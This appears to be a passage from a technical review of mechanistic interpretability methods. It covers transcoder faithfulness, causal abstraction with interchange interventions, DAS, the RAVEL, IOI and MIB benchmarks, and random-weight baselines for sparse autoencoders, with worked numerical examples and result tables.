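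These tests have no single success rate, but the researchers also ran broader ones. They ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later latents with the influence predicted from the graph, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The differences grew substantially over later layers.

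The tests in the individual case studies are easier to pass than they look. The researchers usually changed whole groups of latents, often had to push them to negative values to alter the answer, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. They also kept the attention patterns fixed in the original model. Under those conditions, a direct edge is almost certain to pass, because the test repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge. Checking whether the change also has the predicted effects further along the path is more informative.

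### The right output from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output perfectly on its training data and still compute it differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each input number separately. On random sparse inputs, a transcoder learned the correct solution, with separate latents for the positive and negative values of each number. When copies of a single point, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a latent just for that point. Training for sparsity favors this solution because it uses one active latent instead of three.

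The mistake shows up when the input changes slightly. Suppose the memorised latent has the value ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes that value to the first three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1), it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If x₂ falls to 0.5, the real layer gives (1, 0.5, 1), but this latent alone gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). In a graph built on this latent, the second input would wrongly appear to affect the first output.

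Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes that measure how each output number responds to each input number. In the toy example, this training removed the memorised latent but left some other latents slightly off.

Cross-layer transcoders can also produce an unfaithful graph. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network that computes a Boolean function in two steps. The transcoder can replace these with separate one-step paths from the input, because a latent that is already active can write to a later layer with little added sparsity penalty. The transcoder's outputs still match the network's, but the graph no longer shows that the second step depends on the first.

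It is hard to tell when a graph leaves out part of a language model's mechanism, because nobody knows the true circuit. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs built from per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. The per-layer graph contained a path through seven Copenhagen latents, plus Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced one another. The cross-layer graph reduced the Copenhagen chain to latents in the first layer. The cross-layer graph is much easier to read, but if the reinforcement also occurs in the original model, it omits part of the mechanism.

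Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how closely transcoders match the MLPs they imitate. In 13 public transcoders, they found many latents whose encoder and decoder both closely matched a single neuron. These latents were a minority of the dictionary but often accounted for about half of all activity in late layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron-like latents alone matched that score, while the rest together reached only about 0.05.

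They also found that earlier comparisons had underestimated neurons. Like Ameisen and colleagues, they found that keeping only the most active neurons damaged predictions more than using transcoders did. But after they trained a single linear correction for the neurons' combined output, the neurons preserved predictions better than the transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately.

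These results weaken the claim that transcoders reveal mechanisms hidden from neurons, but they don't refute it, because the Jacobian describes only responses to very small changes and the study did not broadly test the two groups of latents by intervention. In a case study of addition in Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the contributions of neuron-like latents did reduce accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Preliminary evidence from two cross-layer transcoders shows that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron.

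### A faithful circuit can contain mixed latents

Even if the graph matches the original model, its individual latents may not correspond to separate variables. For example, the two latents from the section on interventions, with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), together represent the activation (8, 0) when each has a value of 5. Suppose the first coordinate determines whether the verb is singular or plural, the second determines its tense, and all averages are zero.

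A circuit with both latents has a faithfulness of 1 for singular versus plural, because it keeps the whole first coordinate. Its completeness is 0, because ablating both latents removes that coordinate. But ablating only the first latent leaves (4, −3), which halves the first coordinate and also changes the tense. Neither score shows this, because both scores treat the circuit as a set and measure only one behaviour.

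Error nodes add to the problem, because much of a circuit's faithfulness can come from an error term that contains several concepts. The SHIFT experiment has a similar limit. It shows that ablating 55 latents together removes gender, but not that each latent represents an aspect of gender and nothing else.

### Backup causes and ambiguous effects

A circuit can also leave out latents that matter. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so it still breaks if one is taken away, and testing one cause at a time finds no cause.

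The same could happen with two latents that activate a third. Suppose either one alone raises the third to 9, and both together raise it to 10. Ablating one lowers it by only 1, while ablating both lowers it by 10. If the threshold for inclusion is 2, the circuit will contain neither.

Preemption is a related case in which one cause keeps the other from acting. If Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first, Billy's hits nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. The backup attention heads mentioned earlier work like this. Ablation may find the main head, but the backup has no visible effect until someone disables the main one.

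Mueller recommends testing groups of components, and activating a latent where it is normally inactive as well as ablating it where it is active. He also notes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several causes contribute to the same output, their effects often add up, and each is then large enough to detect. Low completeness scores are also reassuring, because ablating the agreement circuits would not have eliminated the behaviour if strong backups had existed outside them.

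Chains of causes can also mislead because latent A can affect latent B, and B the output, without A affecting the output. Similarly, suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder didn't cause the survival, since the hiker would have lived without it.

A circuit that keeps only nodes with an effect on the output can therefore omit the steps that explain an important latent. Mueller found an example in a circuit that Marks and colleagues had built for Pythia, where a layer 3 latent for continuing sequences such as 1, 2, 3 had no incoming edges. When Mueller measured effects on that latent's value instead of on the model's output, the missing steps appeared. Latents for particular numbers led to latents for lists of numbers, which led to latents for increasing sequences. The new graph also included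 latents for numbers in citations, which may reflect the chosen texts more than how the model counts.

Attribution graphs risk the opposite mistake. Ameisen and colleagues decide which nodes to keep by adding up the strengths of all paths to the output, ignoring the signs of the edges. If a latent raises the answer's logit by 1 along one path and lowers it by 1 along another, its total effect is zero and ablating it would leave that logit unchanged, but its influence score is still positive. The latent may still belong in an explanation of how the model computes the answer.

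## Do latents match causal variables that are known in advance?

Circuit studies start with latents and try to work out what each one does. Researchers can instead start by listing the variables that a task seems to need, such as the carried 1 in addition, and check whether any set of latents behaves like one of them. This test is stricter because the hypothesis predicts the model's exact answer to every intervention before anyone runs it.

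### Causal abstraction

Such tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops for interpretability research. A neural network contains thousands of interacting numbers, but a much simpler causal model may still describe what it does. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if interventions on the model's variables have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network.

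Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with two-digit addition in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Call the tens digits of the two numbers x₁₀ and y₁₀ and the units digits x₁ and y₁. The causal model is the method taught in school:

carry = 1 if x₁ + y₁ > 9, otherwise 0

last digit = (x₁ + y₁) mod 10

leading digits = x₁₀ + y₁₀ + carry

A researcher then proposes an alignment, for instance that two particular latents at the second number's token hold the carry. To test it, she makes the same interchange intervention in the causal model and in the network. The base input is 17 + 25, which has a carry of 1 because 7 + 5 = 12, and the counterfactual input is 30 + 47, which has a carry of 0 because 0 + 7 = 7. If the causal model runs on the base with the counterfactual's carry, the leading digit is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the last digit is still 2, so the predicted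 answer is 32.

A researcher runs the network on 17 + 25 but sets the two latents to the values they take on 30 + 47. An answer of 32, which is the result without the carried 1, supports the alignment. If the answer is still 42, the swap had no effect on it. If the answer is 77, the latents transferred the whole answer to 30 + 47.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs on which the network and the causal model agree:

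IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[ N(b; Π ← Π(c)) = H(b; X ← X(c)) ]

The sum runs over n pairs of a base b and a counterfactual c. N is the network, H is the causal model, X is the variable, and Π is the part of the activation aligned with X. The arrow means that X or Π takes its value from the counterfactual. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs of N and H match and 0 otherwise.

The score depends heavily on the choice of pairs. With 17 + 75 as the base and 11 + 71 as the counterfactual, swapping the carry should change the answer from 92 to 82. But 82 is also the correct answer to 11 + 71, so replacing the entire activation would also pass the test. Mueller and colleagues found what looked like a carry variable in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 8B when they used pairs like this, but the same approach failed completely on random pairs. They concluded that the approach had probably found the tens digit of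 the answer.

### Learning which part to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the part of the activation to swap. Let b and c now stand for the activations on the two inputs, and let R be a matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length one. The edited activation is

b′ = b + Rᵀ(Rc − Rb)

This gives b the same coordinates as c along the chosen directions and leaves b's component perpendicular to them unchanged. Suppose R has the single row (0.6, 0.8), b is (2, 1) and c is (3, 4). Their coordinates along that direction are 2 and 5, so b moves 3 units along it, to (3.8, 3.4). Its coordinate along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is 1 before and after the edit.

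R starts random, with a number of rows the researcher chooses in advance. For each training pair, the causal model supplies the answer the network should give after the swap, and training adjusts R to make that answer more probable. The network's weights stay the same.

An SAE already has its directions, so the researcher only has to choose which latents to swap. The usual approach is to learn a mask. Each latent gets a trainable number w, and its new value is a mixture of its values on the two inputs:

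z′ = (1 − σ(w/T)) z_b + σ(w/T) z_c

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The temperature T falls during training, which moves the weight on the counterfactual's value close to 0 or 1. If w is 0.5, for example, that weight is 0.51 at T = 10 and 0.99 at T = 0.1.

Neurons are a fair baseline because a mask can also be learned over them from the same examples, so only the units differ.

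### Moving Paris to Japan

The RAVEL benchmark, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. Suppose a researcher replaces the country information in the activation for Paris with the country information from Tokyo. The model should now complete a prompt about the country of Paris with "Japan", but still complete a prompt about the language of Paris with "French". Swapping the whole activation would change both answers.

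Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) used part of this benchmark in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They tried to change the country the model gives for a city without changing the continent, and the reverse. GPT-2 small is poor at geography, so they put five worked examples in each prompt and kept only cities with single-token names whose country and continent the model gave correctly. That left 40 cities, or 1,600 pairs for each attribute. They intervened on the residual stream at the city's name.

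They tested four public SAEs. OpenAI's uses TopK, and Joseph Bloom's uses a ReLU with the L1 penalty. Apollo Research trained the other two "end to end", meaning that their loss also measures how much the reconstruction changes the model's output. For one of these, the loss also includes a term for the activations in later layers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after swaps in layer 1 that should change only the country.

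| Units swapped | Country changes | Continent stays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 93 | 94 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Apollo SAE, output and later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 |
| Apollo SAE, output only | 84 | 24 | 54 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 |

In layer 5, neurons averaged 73, the OpenAI SAE averaged 70, and DAS again reached 94. Of the SAEs, only OpenAI's matched the neurons across layers.

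Matching them is a weak result, though, because an average of about 70 is compatible with almost no separation between country and continent. The neuron mask swapped 89% of all neurons to change the country, but only 12% to change the continent. Swapping 89% replaced nearly the whole activation, which probably kept the continent right mainly when the two cities shared one. Swapping 12% left nearly everything in place, so the country stayed the same but the continent usually did too. The OpenAI SAE's masks also swapped more to change the country (about 70% of the active latents) than to change the continent (about a third).

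The other SAEs' reconstructions lost some of the model's knowledge even before any latents were swapped. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 activation with its reconstruction, the model still named the right country for 95% of prompts with the OpenAI SAE, but for only 56% with Bloom's. They do not mention adding the error term back during the swaps, and without it a poor reconstruction would lower the score however well the latents separate the attributes. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the result for the second Apollo SAE, whose reconstruction preserved only 1% of the model's country knowledge, yet whose swaps produced the right country 86% of the time.

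The DAS score also calls for caution because the training and test pairs came from the same 40 cities. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, far more than the number of cities, so DAS could have fit each city individually. The result shows that suitable subspaces exist for these cities, but it is weaker evidence that they would work for others.

### Changing a name in a sentence

A second comparison uses indirect object identification (IOI), one of the most studied tasks in the field. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". GPT-2 small does this by detecting the repeated name and copying the other one.

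Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built their test in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* around three attributes of each sentence: the name that should come next (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute they computed a vector u, the average activation over sentences with that value minus the overall average. To change Mary into Anna, they edited the activation a like this:

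a′ = a − u(Mary) + u(Anna)

They then checked whether the model predicted the same next token after each edit as it did when they patched in the activation from a real sentence about Anna. These supervised edits, which each removed one vector and added another, produced the same token more than 80% of the time for every attribute and every part of the circuit they tested. The three attributes therefore describe what the circuit uses, at least for these template sentences.

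The SAE evaluation did not assume that any latent corresponds to a single attribute. For each sentence, a greedy search chose up to k latents to remove from the original activation or add from the counterfactual one, to bring the original as close as possible to the counterfactual. The search could choose different latents for each sentence.

Editing two to six latents in SAEs trained only on IOI sentences could change the order of the names. Edits could also change the next name, but only to a small extent. For the repeated name, the test was not very informative because the unedited model often already matched the real patch. The successful edits also removed more of the activation than the supervised edits did.

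SAEs trained on ordinary web text did much worse. They often needed changes to 32 or more latents, and some of these edits removed almost the entire reconstruction. As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on IOI sentences while keeping the decoder directions at their random starting values. These control SAEs did about as well as the web-text SAEs, but clearly worse than IOI SAEs with trained decoders.

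One failure, which the researchers call occlusion, fits the training objective's bias towards large components. In one attention head, both names influenced the output by about the same amount, but the SAEs found many latents for the next name and few for the repeated one, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When the researchers shrank the vectors for the next name, more latents for the repeated name appeared.

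The negative result was partly due to poor training, as the researchers had not tuned their SAEs much. Makelov's follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, describes the original evaluation as mostly exploratory. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (2024) reported that, after a wider search over training settings, SAEs trained on IOI data came close to the supervised vectors. Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, beat the original design throughout, and TopK beat Gated in most cases. Sparser SAEs also tended to allow better edits. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Makelov and his co-authors call the newer designs competitive with supervised features.

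This is the best result for SAEs in any of these comparisons. But the follow-up's finding is for SAEs trained on sentences from the task itself, and someone exploring an unfamiliar behaviour with a public SAE would not have such an SAE. The finding also depends on a separate search for each sentence. Choosing new latents for each input is enough for editing, but it is a weaker kind of match than a fixed set that always plays the role of one variable.

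### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB requires such a fixed set. It compares methods on five tasks, including RAVEL, addition and multiple-choice questions, and covers models larger than GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues took the SAEs from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections.

One multiple-choice prompt, for example, states that a box is brown and then asks for its color, with four options labelled A to D. The causal model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right option is fourth in the base, with the letter D, and second in the counterfactual, with the letter Q. Replacing the base's position with the counterfactual's should make the model answer B, the letter of the base's second option. Replacing the answer letter instead should make it answer Q. Because the two swaps should give different answers, a method that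 confuses the variables will lose points.

For each layer, the researchers tried a few token positions and kept the best one. The table gives IIA averaged over layers, in percent, with the best layer in brackets. The first three columns are for Gemma-2 2B and the last is for Llama-3.1 8B.

| Part swapped | Continent of a city | Country of a city | Position of the right option | Carry (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
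| DAS subspace | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 77 (93) | 54 (65) |
| Masked neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 63 (84) | 47 (58) |
| Masked SAE latents | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 51 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Full vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 44 (77) | 35 (45) |

DAS scores highest in every column. For continents, latents and neurons score almost the same. For countries, choosing among latents works no better than swapping the whole vector, and on the multiple-choice task it is clearly worse than choosing among neurons. The neurons are again coordinates of the residual stream, so they are not a demanding baseline.

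Two details in the benchmark's appendix affect what these scores mean. Every SAE intervention keeps the error term from the base input. Even if the mask swaps all the latents, the activation becomes

b′ = ĉ + (b − b̂)

where b̂ and ĉ are the reconstructions. Anything the error b − b̂ holds about the position of the right option therefore stays in place. Masks on neurons leave no such remainder.

This may explain why the latents score below the full vector in the table. A mask can swap every latent, which would be nearly the same as swapping the full vector if the errors were harmless. Yet for the position of the right option, the full vector scores 77 in its best layer and the latents reach only 65. The masks may also have been hard to train, since the multiple-choice task has only about 100 training examples. But the latents also score below the full vector on a set of grade-school science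 questions with about 2,250 training examples, where the full vector reaches 74, the latents 70 and the neurons 80. The error term puts SAEs at a disadvantage in this test, but it is also a real limitation, since the latents only partly represent a variable that lies partly in the error.

The masks could also select many latents, because their training included no penalty for swapping more of them. Mueller and colleagues do not report how many were selected. A high score would therefore show that some set of latents, possibly a very large one, behaves like the variable, but not whether a single latent corresponds to "continent" or "country". DAS also used a large subspace for RAVEL, with an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions, or 288 in Gemma-2 2B.

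### Is the comparison fair to SAEs?

DAS is trained to find the target variable and an SAE is not. This is a good reason not to expect SAEs to match DAS, and Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as an upper reference point for unsupervised methods. But this difference in training does not explain the comparison with neurons, because the neurons were not chosen to represent continents either, and their masks had the same supervision as the masks on latents.

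A more serious worry is that the variables are human guesses. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a task may have several equally good descriptions and that an SAE could have found a different one. For example, its latents might stand for combinations such as "Mary, mentioned first". A fixed mask could not use these latents to change only the order of the names, because swapping in their values from a sentence about other people would also bring in the wrong name. The sentence-by-sentence search could change the order by removing "Mary, mentioned first" and adding "Mary, mentioned second". This difference may be one reason SAEs look better in the IOI study than in MIB.

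Researchers can guess wrong about which variables a model uses, and the carry variable in addition may be an example. No method does well on it, and scores on Gemma-2, which splits numbers into single digits, are close to chance. An alignment that changed nothing would score about 25% overall, because it would be right on about half of the random pairs, where the carry happens to be the same, and on none of the pairs designed to change the carry. Even DAS averages only 31% on Gemma-2. These models may not compute a carry at all, and the addition graph from Claude 3.5 Haiku also had no separate step for it. The low score for SAE latents on this variable is therefore weak evidence against SAEs.

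The position of the correct option is a better test case. DAS reaches 93% in one layer with only 16 dimensions, which is decent evidence that Gemma-2 represents this variable in a small linear subspace. A wrong hypothesis about the model is therefore a less likely explanation for the latents' 65%.

### When the alignment is too flexible

That argument assumes that a high DAS score means the network really contains the variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines this assumption under more flexible alignments. It points out that, because the definition of causal abstraction does not require variables to lie in linear subspaces, a researcher could pass the activation through any reversible function φ, swap some of the resulting numbers, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹.

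They prove that with no limit on φ, any network that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm that solves it. The theorem assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text, and that different inputs produce different activations. It also assumes that every output can be reached from every layer and that the network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

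The addition example illustrates why this works. Because 17 + 25 and 30 + 47 produce different activations, φ can map each to a code that stores the carry in one number and everything else in the others. Replacing the carry from 17 + 25 with the one from 30 + 47 gives a code for "17 + 25 with a carry of 0". Since φ⁻¹ can be as complicated as necessary, it can map this code to an activation that makes the network answer 32. The same method works for every pair of inputs, so the resulting alignment has an IIA of 100%, even though φ has done the arithmetic.

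Sutter and colleagues found such functions in practice by training reversible neural networks as alignment functions for IOI, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The causal model had one variable, indicating whether the names came in the same order both times. The alignment was perfect even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned the task either, but they still aligned with the algorithm less accurately.

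Linear alignments, by contrast, approached a perfect score in the 410-million-parameter model only once it was fully trained, and they improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy. That makes it more plausible that DAS finds variables the model has learned, but does not guarantee it. Sutter and colleagues also cite studies in which methods of this kind scored above chance on random networks, and they see no principled way to decide how complex an alignment should be allowed to be. Earlier research on probes had the same problem, because a powerful enough classifier can learn a concept itself instead of finding it in the activations.

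The theorem proves that a perfect alignment exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Tests on unfamiliar names, templates and cities are therefore still informative. Sutter and colleagues describe the alignment in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

A mask over fixed SAE latents has far less freedom than a trained subspace, let alone a non-linear function. If a small mask reached a high IIA on new inputs, the result would therefore be harder to dismiss as an artifact of the method. But because the mask is so constrained, a low IIA may result from limitations of the dictionary, even if the model has the variable.

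### The 2025 shared task

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to beat MIB's baselines. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) summarise the entries in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Only one team entered the part on causal variables. It submitted two extensions of DAS and no new method based on SAEs. The first extension adds a small non-linear network during training, and the second adds only a simple non-linear function. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 8B in the same format as before. The team did not submit a score for the first extension on the carry variable.

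| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked SAE latents | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) | 38 (55) |
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 54 (65) |
| DAS with a simple non-linear function | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) | 53 (65) |
| DAS with a small non-linear network | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) | – |

The large gains on RAVEL widen the gap between SAEs and supervised methods. The simple version did as well on RAVEL as the more powerful one, so extra flexibility does not seem to explain the whole improvement. It also did not change the score for the carry variable, which would be surprising if the method could fit any variable.

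Arad and colleagues still warn, citing Sutter and colleagues, that non-linear methods may learn a variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. One obvious control would be to run the same methods on a copy of Llama with random weights. If the scores for countries stayed high, the methods would be learning the variable themselves.

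## Would a partly random dictionary pass the same tests?

Random weights also make a useful control for SAEs. If an SAE with partly random weights does as well on a test as a fully trained one, a high score on that test is weak evidence that training found directions the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues built three such SAEs and ran the standard tests on them.

### Freezing part of the SAE

In the frozen-decoder SAE, every decoder direction keeps its random starting value, but training still adjusts the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. In the frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen SAE, training can move each decoder direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting value stays at or above 0.8.

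The researchers trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs, each with 73,728 latents, on the residual stream in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. They tested them on labelling, editing and sparse probing. The editing test, RAVEL, involves changing one attribute of an entity but not its others. For sparse probing, they found the latent whose average value differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a language, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

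The baselines' headline scores are close to those of the trained SAEs, at 0.87 versus 0.90 on labelling, 0.69 versus 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on editing. But the baseline scores for probing and editing come from different baselines. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL editing |
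|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline comes close to the trained SAE in every column. The frozen decoder is the best baseline at probing and the worst at editing. Its directions also carry some information about real activations, because the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance. With uniformly random directions, the variance explained fell to 0.43, but editing performance stayed about the same.

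Some of the gaps are too small to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran each test five times on one public SAE, changing only the random seed. He calculated that a difference between two single-run scores is reliable only if it is at least 0.035 on one-latent probing or 0.016 on labelling. The headline gap of 0.03 is below the probing threshold but above the labelling one. Training a new SAE adds more variation. The trained SAE's editing score had a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, so scores of 0.73 and 0.72 are effectively the same.

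The word "match" overstates how well the baselines did overall. Across two models, three layers and all the baselines, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that the baselines were equally good.

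Which part of the SAE is random also matters, because labelling and probing use only the latents' values, which come from the encoder. The frozen-decoder SAE has a trained encoder, so the frozen-encoder SAE is the more relevant control for these two tests. It did clearly worse, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on labelling, where guessing gives 0.5.

Even so, a probing accuracy of 0.64 is high for a latent whose encoder weights are random. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the test picks the best one.

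### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The closest match on editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is much less random than it sounds. Let s be a direction's random start and t a target direction at right angles to it, both of length one. Training can move the direction to

d = 0.8s + 0.6t

Its length is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, its cosine similarity with the start is 0.8, as required, and its cosine similarity with the target is 0.6. In the 2,304-dimensional activation space used here, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. Even the best of 73,728 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.09 with a given target. Training that started from that direction could raise its similarity with the target to 0.67 without breaking the limit.

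Korznikov and colleagues defend the baseline with a different calculation, which puts the chance of an arbitrary target lying within the permitted region around any of the random starts below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a soft-frozen direction that points exactly at the target, but not one whose cosine similarity with the target is 0.6.

Their experiment with tighter limits is a better defence. The last column gives the highest cosine similarity a direction could reach with a target orthogonal to its initial direction.

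| Minimum similarity to start | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Editing | Highest similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.31 |

At the tightest limit, no direction can get close to such a target, yet the baseline's editing score is only 0.04 below the trained SAE's. A similarity of 0.31 is still about 15 times what chance would typically give, so the baseline has learned something too. But it should have scored much lower on a test of single directions.

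The researchers got the idea for the soft-frozen SAE from watching an ordinary one train. After 5% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions had hardly moved. The researchers suspect that much of an SAE's performance comes from small adjustments to random directions. But they show the directions only after 5% and 10% of training, so it is unclear how far the directions eventually move. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a related problem in SAEs trained with limited compute. Their reconstruction can look converged while the similarity between decoders from different runs is within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries, so a flat loss curve is a poor reason to stop training.

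### Editing well with poor units

Poor directions can produce good edits because RAVEL allows a set of latents to be selected with a trained mask. The latents' side effects can then cancel, as in the earlier example of two latents with opposite second coordinates.

Soft-frozen directions can combine in a similar way. Suppose nine latents each have a component of 0.6 along the same target and 0.8 along their own random start, with the starts at right angles to each other and to the target. If each latent rises by 1, their contributions along the target add up to 5.4, while the random parts combine to a length of only 0.8 × √9 = 2.4. The total change has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the target, although each latent alone has only 0.6.

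A mask over 73,728 latents has plenty of opportunity to find such combinations. Random starts make them harder to find, but not impossible.

Results with the fully frozen decoder show that learned directions still help. In the main experiment, its editing scores were 0.57–0.62 at an L0 of 160 or more, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the trained SAE. The RAVEL score averages whether the target attribute changes and whether the others stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. Above that baseline, the frozen decoder's gain is only about a third to a half of the trained SAE's.

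The same floor makes the results from the other two places nearly useless for comparing trained SAEs with the baselines. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in the middle of Llama-3-8B, every SAE, trained or partly random, scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on editing. The baselines match the trained SAEs there mainly because none of the SAEs can edit the model.

### Tests with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so these comparisons cannot show directly whether an SAE has found them. Researchers can check this directly on artificial data, where they choose the true features themselves. In the synthetic test mentioned earlier, Korznikov and colleagues placed the 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one decoder direction was above 0.8.

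When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly, although all three explained roughly 67% of the variance. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's fixed number of active latents makes training less likely to settle on a different solution.

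The lower recovery rates reported earlier (43% for TopK and 7–9% for the others) come from a version in which features occurred at unequal frequencies, from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 300,000. The rarest features add almost nothing to the average reconstruction error, so training does little to recover them. TopK's advantage did not hold on real activations, where its partly random versions again scored close to the trained one.

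The test is unusually hard in one respect, because its features are crowded together. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a neighbour with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.36. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, which lowers this figure to about 0.15. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would need a billion features to be similarly crowded. Their features are also correlated, and most belong to hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is.

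They gave each SAE 4,096 latents, far fewer than there were features, because they expect SAEs for real models to have fewer latents than features too. They then measured how well each latent's activity matched its closest feature, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Matryoshka SAEs did best, at about 0.88. Supervised classifiers for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to close most of the gap between the SAEs and a perfect score. This is a much milder failure than 7–9% recovery, but it happened even though the data was made entirely of linear features, as SAEs assume.

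Again, an SAE could reconstruct well and still have poor features. Matching pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before selecting the next, explained the most variance but had poor features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features more tightly, these SAEs explained even more variance, but their features got worse.

The ranking of designs is less certain. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on the same benchmark and found TopK best and Matryoshka worst. They used different training settings and a different score, the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest decoder direction. Both groups found that SAEs recovered the true features imperfectly, but a researcher choosing an SAE for causal work could not rely on either ranking alone.

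Data with known features can also be used to check the benchmarks themselves. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on such data and compared their benchmark scores with how well their directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing scores followed this match reasonably well but approached their maximum even when the match was imperfect. Probes using 16 latents identified single features with more than 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, although the average cosine similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

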